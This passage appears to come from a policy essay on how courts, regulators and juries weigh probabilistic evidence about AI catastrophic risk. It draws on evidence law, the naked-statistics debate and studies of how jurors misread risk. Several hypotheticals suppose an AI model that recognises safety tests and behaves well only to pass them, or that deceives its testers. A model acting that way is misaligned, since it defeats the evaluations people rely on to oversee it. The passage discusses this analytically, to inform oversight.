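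For now, a judge who receives an AI-generated probability without an expert has to rely on general rules about relevance, authenticity and prejudice. The judge can still ask for someone who can explain why this system's probabilities are reliable for this kind of question, as the redrafted rule would have required. It is doubtful that anyone could yet do so for catastrophic risk.

### Regulators and European courts

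American agencies do not have to follow the courts' rules of evidence. In a formal hearing, the Administrative Procedure Act lets an agency receive any oral or documentary evidence, although it should exclude anything irrelevant or repetitive. Hearsay can be enough to decide a case. In *Richardson v. Perales* (1971), the Supreme Court let an agency refuse disability benefits based on written medical reports, although the doctors had not testified and the claimant objected. When an agency writes a general rule, it usually publishes a proposal, invites comments and explains its decision, without holding a trial. A court can strike down the rule if the agency's reasoning is arbitrary.

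An agency could therefore read the extinction estimates that the jury in *Musk v. Altman* could not hear. It would still have to decide whether they deserved any weight. If it relied on a survey that its own experts had criticised, a court might later ask why.

Many European courts also focus on how much weight to give evidence. Under Germany's Code of Civil Procedure, judges decide whether a factual claim is true according to their free conviction, based on everything they have heard, and must give their reasons. They may not ignore logic or established scientific knowledge. The court usually appoints the expert, which makes it harder for the parties to choose one who will give a favourable number but can leave the judge dependent on one person's view. The European Union's courts, which can review fines against developers under the AI Act, also evaluate evidence freely.

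A German judge could read Russell's borrowed probabilities and explain in the judgment why they proved little, and the losing side could challenge that explanation on appeal. An American jury that heard the same figures would return a verdict without revealing whether they had affected it.

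## Whether statistics alone can prove a case

A civil claimant usually has to show that a claim is more likely than not. Yet courts often refuse to decide a case on an admitted probability above 50% if it is naked statistical evidence, which gives only the frequency of something in a group and nothing specific to the case. Lawyers and philosophers have argued since the 1970s about whether this refusal makes sense. Their answers affect how much a developer can prove from an industry's clean record, or the victim of an AI disaster from a company's market share.

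### Gatecrashers and buses

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021) recounts the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen's example of a rodeo with 1,000 spectators, of whom only 499 had paid. The organisers issued no tickets, and no witness can say who paid, so the probability that any given spectator is a gatecrasher is 50.1%. If that were enough to prove a claim, the organisers could sue all 1,000 people and win every case, including 499 against people who had paid. Most people think they should win none. But courts that rejected every claim would make 501 mistakes instead of 499, so a wish to avoid errors cannot explain that view.

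A similar problem arose in a real case, *Smith v. Rapid Transit Inc* (Spalding, 1945). Betty Smith was driving through Winthrop, Massachusetts, at about one in the morning when an oncoming bus forced her into a parked car. She could describe it only as a "great big, long, wide affair". Rapid Transit had the only franchise to run a bus line on that street, and its timetable listed a 12:45 departure that should have been coming towards her at about that time. The state's highest court still held that a jury could not find the company liable, because the bus might have been a private or chartered one. Spalding, who wrote the opinion, thought the court needed an "actual belief" that her claim was true, and that "mathematical chances" in its favour were not enough.

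Nobody in that case mentioned a percentage, so later writers supplied one. Enoch, Spectre and Fisher (2012), in *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge*, imagine that the Blue Bus Company owns 70% of the buses in the area and that there is no witness. They compare this with a case where a witness who is right 70% of the time recognises the bus as a Blue Bus. Courts accept the witness but not the market share, although relying on either would lead to the wrong result in 30 cases out of 100. Non-lawyers share this reluctance, and the philosopher Ross notes that psychologists have confirmed it in experiments. It also persists at much higher probabilities. If 99 of 100 prisoners in a yard kill a guard, few people would convict a prisoner picked at random.

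### What the statistics might lack

Thomson (1986), in *Liability and Individualized Evidence*, suggested that people find statistical evidence inadequate because it lacks a causal link to what the defendant did. In her version, Red Cab runs 60% of the taxis in town, and an unidentified taxi causes a crash. If a witness says the taxi looked red, a red taxi would explain why the witness thinks so. If Red Cab had held a drunken party for its drivers that evening, the party would explain why one of them drove badly. Red Cab's share of the taxis has no such connection with the crash.

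Some statistics do have a causal link to the fact they are used to prove. If the racial make-up of a company's workforce differs sharply from that of the local population, an intention to discriminate would explain both the difference and the company's refusal to hire the plaintiff. Thomson values the causal link because it is a kind of guarantee, without which jurors who reach the right verdict are just lucky.

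Martin Smith (2018) objects in *When Does Evidence Suffice for Conviction?* that a lying witness's testimony also has no causal link to the truth, yet a court with no reason to doubt the witness can properly rely on it. Thomson could answer that jurors in a civil case need only think it more likely than not that the link exists. But then it is hard to see why a 70% chance of a causal link should count for more than an 80% chance that the company did it.

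Enoch and colleagues look instead at what the court would have believed if the claim had been false. In their lottery example, someone who holds a ticket with a one-in-a-million chance of winning does not know that it has lost. Someone who checks the numbers in a newspaper does know, even if a possible misprint makes them just as likely to be wrong. If the ticket had won, the newspaper would probably have shown it, but the odds would have been the same. Philosophers call a belief sensitive if the person would probably not have held it had it been false. A finding based on market share is not sensitive, because Blue Bus would still own 70% of the buses if another company's bus had caused the accident.

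Enoch and colleagues don't think courts should value knowledge for its own sake. They ask readers whether they would rather their children live under a legal system that convicts only when the court knows the defendant is guilty, or one that convicts fewer innocent people. They consider choosing the first a kind of fetishism. They object to naked statistics because of incentives instead. Suppose that 98% of spectators are gatecrashers and that John is deciding whether to buy a ticket. If the court will convict him on that statistic whether or not he buys one, the law gives him no reason to buy it.

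Smith uses the example of a looted shop to show a problem with the test of sensitivity. A hundred people leave with televisions, only one of them has paid, and the police stop Joe with a television. The evidence is sensitive to Joe's guilt if he is an opportunist who would have had no television without the theft, but not if he is the one who paid. The court would therefore have to know whether Joe was guilty before it could apply the test. The incentive argument avoids this problem but may apply too broadly. Enoch and colleagues concede that it also seems to apply to evidence of motive, which courts accept without much worry even though a suspect has the motive whether or not they commit the crime.

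Smith proposes that a court should find someone liable only if a mistake would call for an explanation. If a witness says that a Blue Bus caused the accident and it didn't, somebody must have lied, hallucinated or seen a misleading logo. If 90% of buses are Blue Buses and another company's bus caused the accident, no explanation is needed. He offers this as a requirement that a court could add to high probability.

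DNA evidence is a problem for this rule. Police sometimes identify a suspect only by searching a database, and an innocent person's profile could match by chance. Smith's rule would forbid a conviction on the match alone, but some American appeals courts have allowed one. A Missouri court approved of such a conviction where the chance of another source was one in a quintillion and the location and amount of DNA were inconsistent with casual contact. Smith accepts that the conflict might be a reason to reject his rule rather than the convictions. Blome-Tillmann argues in *Statistical Evidence, Normalcy, and the Gatecrasher Paradox* that the rule fails even in the cases it was meant to solve.

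### Live alternatives, missing evidence and better stories

The philosopher Sarah Moss argues that jurors in a civil case must know that the defendant is probably liable, and that a high credence in liability is not enough. They lack this knowledge while a live alternative remains, such as the possibility that the defendant is one of the 499 spectators who paid. It is hard to say which alternatives are live. Jurors who believe a witness have not ruled out that the witness is mistaken. If they may ignore that possibility until they have a reason to consider it, Moss needs to explain why they may not also ignore the possibility that the defendant is the one innocent prisoner in a hundred.

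Cohen's diagnosis drew on the economist John Maynard Keynes, who distinguished the balance of the evidence from its weight, meaning how much relevant evidence there is. Seven heads in ten tosses and 7,000 heads in 10,000 both suggest a coin that lands heads 70% of the time, but the longer series is a much better basis for a bet. Later scholars turned this distinction into practical advice. David Kaye argued that a court should lower its estimate of a claim's probability when the claimant offers nothing but a statistic, because the lack of other evidence is suspicious. Dale Nance argued that a claimant should lose if evidence that one would expect to see is missing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that in the prison yard no further evidence exists, through no one's fault. The rodeo is a less convincing counterexample, since the organisers could have issued tickets.

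Ronald Allen and Michael Pardo think the whole debate misdescribes trials. In their view, known as relative plausibility, courts compare the parties' explanations of the evidence and accept the more plausible one. Blue Bus's market share doesn't explain anything about the accident, so the claimant has not offered a better explanation than the defendant. The theory also deals with an old puzzle. A claimant who proves two independent points to 70% has apparently succeeded on each, but the probability that both are true is only 49%. Under relative plausibility, the court doesn't have to multiply these probabilities because it compares complete explanations.

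However, the better of two accounts can still be improbable. If the claimant's account is 30% likely and the defendant's is 10%, the truth is probably something neither side has suggested. This is a serious problem for safety cases, where the greatest danger may be one nobody has listed.

### Accepting the statistics

A minority would accept statistics alone as proof. Krauss (2022), in *Statistical Evidence*, defends them as sufficient for civil liability and even for conviction. Others who share this view regard the usual intuition against it as a bias in favour of familiar evidence, and cite research showing how often eyewitnesses are wrong. If Blue Bus causes 70 of every 100 accidents in which nobody can identify the bus, a court that always finds the company liable will make 30 mistakes, compared with 70 if it never does.

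Blue Bus would pay for all 100 accidents, including those its smaller rivals caused. The rivals would never pay, so they would have little financial reason to hire careful drivers. A court could avoid this by making each company pay for a share of every accident. The California Supreme Court did something similar in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980). Many companies had sold the same harmful drug, and the victim could not tell which of them had made the doses that caused her cancer, so the court based liability on market share.

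None of these theories fits every case. The arguments about incentives and missing evidence are probably the most useful to an adjudicator, because a decision could worsen incentives and a party could supply missing evidence.

### Choosing the group

Every frequency also depends on the choice of reference class, the group of past cases used to calculate it. In 1991, customs officers at New York's JFK Airport caught Charles Shonubi with 427.4 grams of heroin in his digestive tract. He had made seven earlier trips between Nigeria and the United States. To help the judge set a sentence, an expert used records of 117 other Nigerian smugglers caught at the airport to calculate a 99% probability that Shonubi had carried at least 2,090.2 grams across those seven trips. But Shonubi was also a toll collector on the George Washington Bridge, and using toll collectors as the reference class would presumably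 have produced a much lower estimate. An appeals court rejected the expert's estimate in 1997.

Smugglers seem to be the obvious choice for the more relevant group, but the choice is often harder. Suppose developers have released 2,000 AI systems and two of them caused serious power cuts, a rate of 0.1%. If only ten of the systems could control electricity networks, and the two that caused power cuts were among them, the rate for such systems is 20%. A developer seeking permission to release another one would prefer the 0.1% figure. It might also point out that one of the ten used the same safeguards as the new system and caused no power cuts, which gives a rate of zero from a single case.

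A traditional answer is to use the narrowest class with reliable statistics. This rules out the 0.1% and the zero, though ten cases are too few to show that the true rate is close to 20%. The philosopher James Franklin would define the class by every feature that the data show to be relevant to the outcome. That works well for smugglers but less well for a new model when there are no past data on its most important features. Allen and Pardo conclude that such probabilities are arbitrary measures of the strength of evidence. Their critics reply that the same problem affects witness testimony, since a witness can belong both to the class of people who give detailed descriptions and to the class of people who look nervous. An adjudicator can at least require the developer to calculate the rate for several plausible classes and defend the one it chooses.

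### Past blame and future risk

In the gatecrashing and bus accident cases, a court must decide whether to blame somebody for a past event, whereas a safety regulator must decide what to do about a future risk. People routinely make decisions about future risks on frequencies alone. Insurers set premiums this way, and doctors recommend screening to whole age groups. Enoch and colleagues give the example of avoiding sandwiches from a deli with a bad record, and suggest that people may not distrust statistics at all when making some decisions about precautions and resources.

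Two reasons justify the difference. A regulator that requires every model to have a certain safeguard does not accuse any developer of wrongdoing, so it does no injustice to developers whose models were already safe. A future harm also has no witnesses and has left no traces, so a regulator that waited for evidence as specific as a witness's testimony might not act until the harm had happened.

The original worry applies again if a regulator relies on statistics about people or companies. Suppose it refused a start-up a licence because 60% of start-ups had misreported their test results. An honest start-up would be in the same position as a spectator who had paid, because nothing it did could have changed the decision.

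Acting on a risk is also different from telling other people they are safe. Thomson observes that someone who says "I know" invites others to rely on the claim, and needs a surer guarantee the more they could lose. A vague memory is enough to assure a friend that there is chicken in the fridge, but not if being wrong would have terrible consequences. By the same reasoning, a modest frequency might justify a precaution, but a developer needs much better evidence to assure the public that its model will not cause a catastrophe.

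### Two claims about an AI model

Suppose one developer supports its application by claiming "no catastrophe in a million deployments", a count that includes every company's models, and another by claiming "tests aimed at this failure found none". The theories imply different things about the two claims.

| What the theory asks for | A million deployments of other models | Targeted tests of this model |
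|---|---|---|
| A causal link | None, unless the models are safe for a shared reason | The model's safety would explain the results |
| Sensitivity | The record would be the same if this model were dangerous | A dangerous model would probably have failed |
| Errors that need explaining | This model could simply be the exception | Something must have been wrong with the tests |
| No live alternatives | This model may differ from the others | The model may behave differently in use |
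| Enough evidence | Nobody has examined this model | Somebody has, but only for one failure |
| The better explanation | Earlier models may have been too weak to do harm | The model may have recognised the tests |
| High probability only | Strong evidence if the models are alike | Strong evidence if the tests usually catch the failure |

Most of the theories favour the targeted tests, and incentives are another reason to prefer them. If regulators accepted the industry's record as proof, a developer would get the same decision however much it spent on safety, just as John would be held liable whether or not he paid to enter the rodeo. Targeted tests reward a developer for fixing the failure, although they also reward it for merely training the model to pass.

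A targeted test can satisfy most of these theories and still be weak evidence. Suppose a safe model always passes and a dangerous one passes only 5% of the time. As in the earlier example, the likelihood ratio is 20, and a pass raises the probability of safety from 50% to 95%. But if a dangerous model has a 50% chance of recognising the test and behaving well, it passes 52.5% of the time. The ratio falls to 1.9, and the probability of safety after a pass falls to 66%. Smith notes that eyewitness evidence can be weak in the same way, because although any particular mistake would need explaining, there may be so many possible explanations that a mistake is quite likely. A regulator therefore has good reason to ask for a probability as well as a specific test.

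The record becomes much better evidence if all million deployments were of the model under review, in the conditions for which the developer wants approval. A model that caused a catastrophe once in 10,000 deployments would have almost no chance of such a record. One that did so once in ten million would still have a 90% chance of it, so the record would reveal little about the rarest failures, or about failures that need a rare opportunity. The record and targeted tests work best together, because the record provides evidence against common failures and the tests cover the rare ones that somebody has thought of.

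### After a disaster

After a disaster, a court must assign blame for a past event, and it faces the bus problem again. Suppose that criminals used an AI model to write software that shut down a hospital. Investigators narrow the source to models from three companies, one of which has 60% of the market. If a court treated that market share as proof, the company would pay for every such attack. Puppe and Wright (2016) report that where causation is generally impossible to prove, some courts have presumed it or made defendants pay in proportion to its probability, as a second-best form of justice.

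Dividing damages by market share is fair only if the products are equally dangerous. Suppose the largest company has 60% of the market, but its safeguards make its model half as likely as the others to help an attacker. It is then responsible for about 43% of the attacks, since 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.4) ≈ 0.43. Charging it 60% of the damages would remove much of the reward for having better safeguards. A court could use test results to adjust the shares, if it trusted the tests.

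Even if everybody knows which model the attackers used, the attackers might have succeeded without it. Suppose attacks rise from 10 a year to 15 after the model's release, and nothing else changes. The probability that the model caused any given attack is one in three, so each victim would lose under the usual standard. If attacks rose to 25, the probability would be 60% and every victim could win. *Liability for Possible Wrongs* criticises this sharp change, noting that many courts see no difficulty once the probability of causation is slightly above 50%. Under proportional liability, the developer would pay a third of each loss in the first case and 60% in the second.

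A disaster is also evidence about the safety case. Take again the developer that was 95% sure of its argument, with a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000 if the argument was right and 1 in 100 if it was wrong. If a catastrophe happens within the year, the probability that the argument was wrong rises from 5% to

(0.05 × 0.01) / (0.05 × 0.01 + 0.95 × 0.0001) ≈ 0.84.

This is not naked statistical evidence in Thomson's sense, because a flaw in the argument could help explain why the disaster happened. Courts already reason similarly under the doctrine of *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), which lets them infer negligence from an accident that would not normally happen without it. But a developer can make a flawed argument without being careless, so a claimant would still have to show that a competent developer would have noticed the flaw.

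Developers can prevent many of these problems by keeping records. Betty Smith had no way to identify the bus, but a company that runs a model on its own servers can log which requests it answered. A regulator could require such logs, and a court could hold their absence against a company that should have kept them. Developers can't log requests to models that anyone can download and run privately, so market share may sometimes be the only evidence of whose model caused the harm.

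## How judges, jurors and officials misread risk numbers

A court or regulator that agrees to consider a probability can still misunderstand it. Psychologists have studied such mistakes mostly with mock jurors, who read or watch an invented case and give a verdict, and sometimes with real judges. The cases involve, for example, DNA, floods and car accidents. No published experiment appears to have asked judges or jurors to interpret an estimate of risk from AI, so it is uncertain how well the results apply to AI safety cases.

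### The prosecutor's fallacy

The prosecutor's fallacy, which arose in *People v. Collins*, confuses the probability of the evidence if the defendant is innocent with the probability that the defendant is innocent. *Interpretation of Statistical Evidence in Criminal Trials* (Thompson and Schumann, 1987) describes an experienced prosecutor who reasoned that if a suspect shares a culprit's blood type found in 10% of people, the suspect is 90% likely to be guilty. By the same logic, if every lawyer owns a briefcase but only one person in ten does, anyone with a briefcase would be 90% likely to be a lawyer.

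Thompson and Schumann gave 144 students a written case about a masked robber. A suspect's hair matched one found in the robber's mask. Half the students read that there was "only a two percent chance" of a match if the suspect was innocent. The others read that 2% of people would match, or about 20,000 in a city of a million. In the first group, 22% put the probability of guilt at exactly 98%, the answer that follows from the prosecutor's fallacy, compared with 4% of the second group. The average estimate was 72% in the first group and 53% in the second, although both had the same evidence.

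People can misread safety test results in the same way. Suppose a test catches 90% of dangerous models and wrongly fails 10% of safe ones. The chance that a model is dangerous, given its result, also depends on how common dangerous models are among those tested. Someone who overlooks this may conclude that a model that passes has a 10% chance of being dangerous and that a model that fails has a 90% chance. The table shows the correct chances if a regulator tests 1,000 models.

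| Dangerous models in the 1,000 | Dangerous models that pass | Safe models that pass | Chance that a model that passes is dangerous | Chance that a model that fails is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 891 | 0.1% | 8% |
| 100 | 10 | 810 | 1.2% | 50% |
| 500 | 50 | 450 | 10% | 90% |
| 900 | 90 | 90 | 50% | 99% |

Suppose a safety test correctly classifies 90% of dangerous models and 90% of safe ones. A model that passes is 90% likely to be safe, and one that fails is 90% likely to be dangerous, only if half of all models are dangerous. The share of models that are dangerous is called the base rate, and nobody knows it for a new kind of AI system. A developer who uses the 90% figure for a model that passed is too optimistic if most such models are dangerous, while a critic who uses it for a model that failed is too pessimistic if few are.

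Judges make this mistake too. Chris Guthrie, Jeffrey Rachlinski and Andrew Wistrich (2001), in *Inside the Judicial Mind*, asked American federal magistrate judges about a barrel that broke loose at a warehouse and injured a passer-by. A carelessly secured barrel breaks loose 90% of the time and a properly secured one 1% of the time, but workers are careless with only one barrel in 1,000. The probability that carelessness caused the accident is therefore

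(0.001 × 0.9) / (0.001 × 0.9 + 0.999 × 0.01) ≈ 8%.

About 40% of the judges correctly chose the lowest range of answers, up to 25%. Another 40% or so chose the highest, above 75%.

People can also give statistical evidence too little weight. In Thompson and Schumann's second experiment, 73 students read about a detective who thought a suspect was 10% likely to be the murderer. The detective then learned that the suspect had the murderer's blood type, which one person in 100 shares. The probability should have risen to about 92%, but the students' average answer was 28%. More than half of the answers stayed at 10%. Two-thirds of the students accepted an argument that the match meant little because about 2,000 people in the city had the same blood type, although hardly any of those people were suspects. A developer could make the same mistake by dismissing a failed safety test because many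 safe models also fail it. If one model in ten is dangerous, failing the test in the table raises the probability that a model is dangerous from 10% to 50%.

These participants were students reading short summaries. In *Statistics in the Jury Box*, Kaye, Hans and colleagues ran a more realistic test by showing people called for jury duty videotaped testimony about DNA in a robbery trial. An expert testified that the DNA excluded 99.98% of people as its source. Some jurors committed the familiar fallacies, but the number did not overwhelm them as a group, contrary to Tribe's fear.

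### Confidence, yearly risk and total risk

Readers can misread "We are 95% sure that the risk is acceptable" in two ways. Some may take the remaining 5% to be the chance of catastrophe, and others may ignore it. In the earlier example, a developer was 95% sure of its argument that the yearly risk was 1 in 10,000, and the overall yearly risk was about 6 in 10,000. Treating the 5% as the chance of catastrophe would overestimate that risk by a factor of more than eighty, and ignoring the 5% would underestimate it by a factor of about six.

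Training in statistics offers little protection against misreading confidence intervals. *Robust Misinterpretation of Confidence Intervals* (Hoekstra et al., 2014) reports that researchers and students both accepted, on average, more than half of six false statements about a 95% confidence interval. One was that the true value had a 95% probability of lying within the interval. If a developer reports 95% confidence, based on 30,000 trials without a failure, that a failure rate is below 1 in 10,000, an official could make the same error and read this as a 95% probability that the rate is that low. That probability also depends on how likely such a low rate was before the trials.

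People can also mistake a frequency from a test for a forecast. Lohn mentions a study in which AI models advocated using tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of simulations. The probability that AI will contribute to a nuclear war also depends on how real crises develop and how much people defer to an AI system's advice, neither of which the simulations measured.

The period a risk figure covers can also confuse people. In *Accident Probabilities and Seat Belt Usage* (1978), Paul Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein told some people that the chance of dying on a single car trip was about 1 in 3.5 million. They told others the equivalent lifetime risk, about 1% over 40,000 trips. Only 10% of the first group expected to wear seat belts more often as a result, compared with 39% of the second.

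The extinction estimate at issue in *Musk v. Altman*, 1% to 3% a year, may seem much less serious than the equivalent 10% to 26% over ten years. Risk limits for individual models can also mislead. If ten developers each run one model at a limit of 1 in 10,000 a year, the total risk over ten years is about 1%.

This calculation assumes that each year's risk is independent of the others, which may be wrong. Suppose an expert says 2% a year because the true figure is equally likely to be zero or 4%. Compounding 2% over 50 years gives 64%, but the correct answer is about 44%, because there is a 50% chance that the risk is zero every year. An adjudicator who needs the total risk over a period should therefore ask the expert for it directly.

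Combining different risks is equally unsafe. A panel of experts rated 18 risks as each having more than a 10% chance of producing a catastrophe by 2030. If those risks were independent, the chance that at least one would do so would be at least 85%. According to MIT Sloan, the researchers warned against combining the figures because the categories overlap and the scenarios may interact.

People who judge a case with several elements also tend to average the strength of the evidence for each element. Fewer than one in ten multiply the probabilities. If a safety case needs all ten of its independent subclaims to be true, and each is 95% likely, a reader who averages would be about 95% sure of the whole case. The actual probability that all ten are true is about 60%.

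### Percentages, frequencies and words

Jurors can weigh the same probability differently depending on how it is worded, though a risk of 0.1% should count the same as a risk of 1 in 1,000. The psychologist Jonathan Koehler gave two groups of mock jurors the same DNA evidence in different words, Times Higher Education reported. In the group that read a percentage emphasising the suspect's own chance of matching by coincidence, 56% thought the suspect was 99% likely to be the source. Only 10% thought so in the group that read a frequency emphasising that other people would match.

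Koehler had changed both the number format and the people it described. Koehler and Macchi (2004), in *Thinking About Low-Probability Events*, varied these separately in a murder case where one person in 100,000 would match by chance. Some mock jurors read about the suspect's chance of matching, and others read about the people in the city who would match. The city had either 500 or 5 million people. In *Comments on "Getting Scarred and Winning Lotteries"* (2009), Koehler and Macchi explain that jurors found the evidence less convincing when the wording made them think of other matching people, as it did when the city was large enough to have about 50 of them. Changing "0.001%" to "1 in 100,000" had only a slight effect.

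Ben Newell and colleagues found a stronger effect of format in scenarios about lotteries and medical treatment. Koehler and Macchi replied that those scenarios directed attention to a single ticket or patient and so did not test their theory. Both sides agree that people take an unlikely event more seriously when they can picture it happening.

A developer can use this to make a risk seem smaller without changing it. "A conversation has a 0.001% chance of helping an attacker" sounds safer than "about 100 of our 10 million conversations will help an attacker". An adjudicator should ask for both the percentage and the count.

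Words are even easier to misunderstand than numbers. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate research for governments, uses "very unlikely" for a probability below 10%. *The Interpretation of IPCC Probabilistic Statements around the World* (Budescu et al., 2014) reports that members of the public in 24 countries took such phrases to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the scientists intended. A phrase meant to describe a small risk may therefore cause unnecessary alarm. But if Anthropic's "very unlikely" had the panel's meaning, it would allow a probability of severe misalignment of almost 10%, nearly a hundred times the 0.1% that Clymer and colleagues gave as an example of an acceptable limit for catastrophe.

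Describing weak evidence in words can lead people to count it in the wrong direction. The psychologist Kristy Martire compared numerical likelihood ratios with the verbal labels that forensic scientists recommend. According to NASW's *Helping jurors understand forensic reports*, a ratio of 4.5 translates to "weak or limited" evidence. Martire and colleagues found that weak evidence of guilt tended to make mock jurors less sure that the defendant was guilty, especially when an expert described it in words. A report of "limited evidence" that a model deceives its testers might similarly reassure an official, even though evidence with a ratio of 4.5 should raise a 10% probability of deception to 33%.

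### Dread and hindsight

People give less weight to probability when they dread the outcome, a tendency that the legal scholar Cass Sunstein called probability neglect. In *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* (2001), Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee asked students how much they would pay to avoid various risks. The median student would pay $1 to avoid a 1% chance of losing $20, and $18 to avoid a 99% chance. For an electric shock, the amounts were $7 and $10. The students gave too much weight to the small chance of a shock and too little to the difference between a small chance and near certainty.

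An official who neglects probability in this way might treat a 1% risk of catastrophe and a 0.001% risk as equally intolerable, and developers would gain little from reducing the risk. People also place special value on eliminating a risk altogether. In *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions*, Viscusi (2015) recalls experiments in which consumers would pay a huge premium to cut the risk from household chemicals from 5 in 10,000 to zero, far more than for much larger reductions that left some risk. A regulator should prefer a safeguard that cuts the chance of a catastrophe from 1% to 0.5% over one that cuts the chance of an equally bad catastrophe from 0.05% to zero, because the first prevents ten times as much expected harm.

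Judges seem less prone than jurors to misread risk. In *Jurors, Judges, and the Mistreatment of Risk by the Courts*, Viscusi (2000) gave accident cases to almost 500 people eligible for jury service. They made their largest errors in cases that combined a low probability with a large loss, as an AI catastrophe would. The state judges he sampled made fewer errors about risk and were less inclined to demand zero risk.

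After a disaster, people think it was more predictable than it was. In *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995), Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski asked participants whether a city should pay someone to operate its drawbridge in winter to protect a riverside property owner from flood damage. The precaution was worthwhile if the yearly probability of a flood was above 10%. Only 24% of those deciding before any flood thought the city should pay. Of those told that a flood had happened, 57% thought the city had been negligent for not doing so.

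Reid Hastie and Kip Viscusi found a strong hindsight effect in a case about a railway accident, although judges were less susceptible than jurors. They argued that juries are poor at setting punitive damages, which punish a defendant instead of compensating a victim. Lempert replied in *Juries, Hindsight, and Punitive Damage Awards* that the research did not justify changing the system.

It is reasonable for an adjudicator to trust a safety argument less after a disaster. In the previous section's example, the probability that the developer's safety argument was wrong rose from 5% to 84% after a catastrophe. Hindsight becomes a bias when the adjudicator assumes that the developer should have known beforehand that the argument was probably wrong. A court can check that assumption against a dated safety case that records the estimates and objections made at the time.

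### Accepting the probability but refusing the verdict

Jurors who understand a probability may still refuse to act on it. In 1992 the psychologist Gary Wells tested a version of the Blue Bus case in which a bus kills a dog. Some mock jurors learned that the Blue Bus Company accounted for 80% of the traffic on the road. Others learned that an attendant at a nearby weigh station had recorded a blue bus shortly before the accident, and that the attendant's records were right 80% of the time. Both groups put the probability that one of the company's buses was responsible at about 80%. But only 8% of the first group held the company liable, compared with 67% of the second.

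Wells suggested that jurors want evidence whose truth depends on what happened. The attendant's record was wrong if the bus was grey, but the traffic figures are correct either way. Philosophers have proposed a similar test, called sensitivity. Niedermeier, Kerr and Messé (1999), in *Jurors' Use of Naked Statistical Evidence*, reproduced the effect and tested other explanations, including that jurors prefer to rely on another person's belief. But jurors accepted a computer program's conclusion as readily as a witness's, as Tripp (2010) recounts in *The Effects of Low versus High Cognitive Load on Judgments of Probability*.

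Niedermeier and colleagues found more support for the idea that jurors hesitate when they can easily imagine the other company's bus causing the accident, but this explained only part of the effect. Hal Arkes and colleagues later found that adding a witness shown to be unreliable in cross-examination could change verdicts without changing the estimated probability. Jurors who ruled for the company also tended to agree that it was unfair to blame a company without proof of direct involvement. Jurors who refuse to find the company liable may therefore be making a moral judgement rather than misunderstanding the number.

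Suppose half of all AI models deceive their testers. An expert might testify that 80% of models trained the way this one was are deceptive, or that a test with 80% accuracy found this model deceptive. Both statements imply an 80% probability that the model is deceptive, but Wells's results suggest that a jury would be much more willing to act on the second. The computer-program experiment by Niedermeier and colleagues suggests that a jury might also accept an automated evaluator's verdict with little resistance, so it is important to ask how often the evaluator is wrong.

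### Punishing a company for its analysis

In 1999 a Los Angeles jury awarded $4.8 billion in punitive damages against General Motors after a fire in a Chevrolet Malibu severely burned its passengers. An internal memo had compared the cost of preventing such fires with the value of the lives saved. According to Viscusi, moving the fuel tank would have cost $8.59 per car, and the company valued the benefit at about $2.20. One juror told reporters that the company seemed to see people as just numbers.

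To test whether jurors punish the analysis itself, Viscusi, in *Corporate Risk Analysis* (2000), gave 489 people eligible for jury service a case about a car with a dangerous electrical system. In the main scenarios, the manufacturer could have prevented ten expected deaths for $40 million but chose not to. A sequel with 206 people tried two other versions. Viscusi's 2015 article reports these results:

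| What the company did | Jurors who favoured punitive damages | Median award |
|---|---|---|
| No analysis | 85% | $1 million |
| Analysis that valued a life at $800,000 | About the same | $3.5 million |
| Analysis that valued a life at $3 million, as the regulator did | No lower | $10 million |
| Analysis by an engineer, which the company ignored | 89% | $3 million |
| Analysis, with an explanation of how similar studies had improved safety | 76% | $1 million |

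Viscusi suspects that jurors anchored on the company's value for a life and thought they had to exceed it to send a message. The evidence that analysis affects the size of awards is clearer than the evidence that it makes them more common. The 2015 article reports no change in frequency, but the abstract of Viscusi's working paper reports an increase.

The jurors may also have had a better reason for the larger awards. The company that did no analysis thought the risk was not significant, whereas the companies that did one had put a price on the expected deaths and accepted them. Many people would consider that more blameworthy. MacCoun adds in *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations* that the result is unsurprising given the public anger over Ford's decision, after a similar calculation, not to make an $11 safety change to its Pinto. The General Motors analysis was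 also a bad cost-benefit analysis. At the $7 million that economists then typically used for the value of a life, the benefit of moving the tank would have been $77 per car, so the company should have moved it.

Viscusi tested analyses that weigh lives against costs, so the results do not show that jurors would punish a developer merely for publishing a risk estimate. Punishment is more likely if the developer states a risk, identifies a safeguard that would reduce it and then declines to pay for that safeguard, because jurors would see proof that it knew. The last row of the table suggests that a developer should explain what it changed because of its estimates and why it rejected the remaining options, although three-quarters of the mock jurors in that row still wanted to punish the company.

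Hiding or avoiding the analysis would be worse for safety. Viscusi believes that verdicts like the one against General Motors led carmakers to stop studying such risks, and he proposes a legal safe harbour. If a company followed the government's method and found that a safety measure cost more than it was worth, it could use the analysis in its defence, but the injured person could not introduce it as evidence. If the measure was worth its cost and the company still rejected it, the analysis would have no protection. The safe harbour would be hard to copy for AI because there is no accepted government method for estimating the chance of an AI catastrophe. A developer could claim protection for a poor estimate while keeping the most revealing evidence from the jury.

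### How the public responds to AI risk figures

The closest evidence on AI comes from opinion research. In AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, about 570 Americans answered informal polls on the chance that very advanced AI would cause human extinction or leave humanity substantially disempowered. The median answer was 11% and the average 24%. People gave substantially lower answers when they chose from buttons showing ranges, perhaps because options such as "less than 1%" made small probabilities seem like acceptable answers. This fits the much larger drop that the Forecasting Research Institute found when it changed both the format and the examples in its own survey.

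Participants then read one of several arguments and answered again. The argument that experts take the risk seriously, which cited a 5% risk, did the worst at raising estimates. Some participants may have started above 5% and moved down towards it. In a first round, where each argument came with counterarguments, 21 people lowered their estimates and seven raised them. AI Impacts describes the polls as small and scrappy, but they give reason not to assume that an expert's probability will always frighten a jury, because some jurors may start with a higher one. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the median member of a self-selected audience at Harvard chose 40–60% before the event, compared with a median of 5% among AI researchers who had answered a similar question in 2023.

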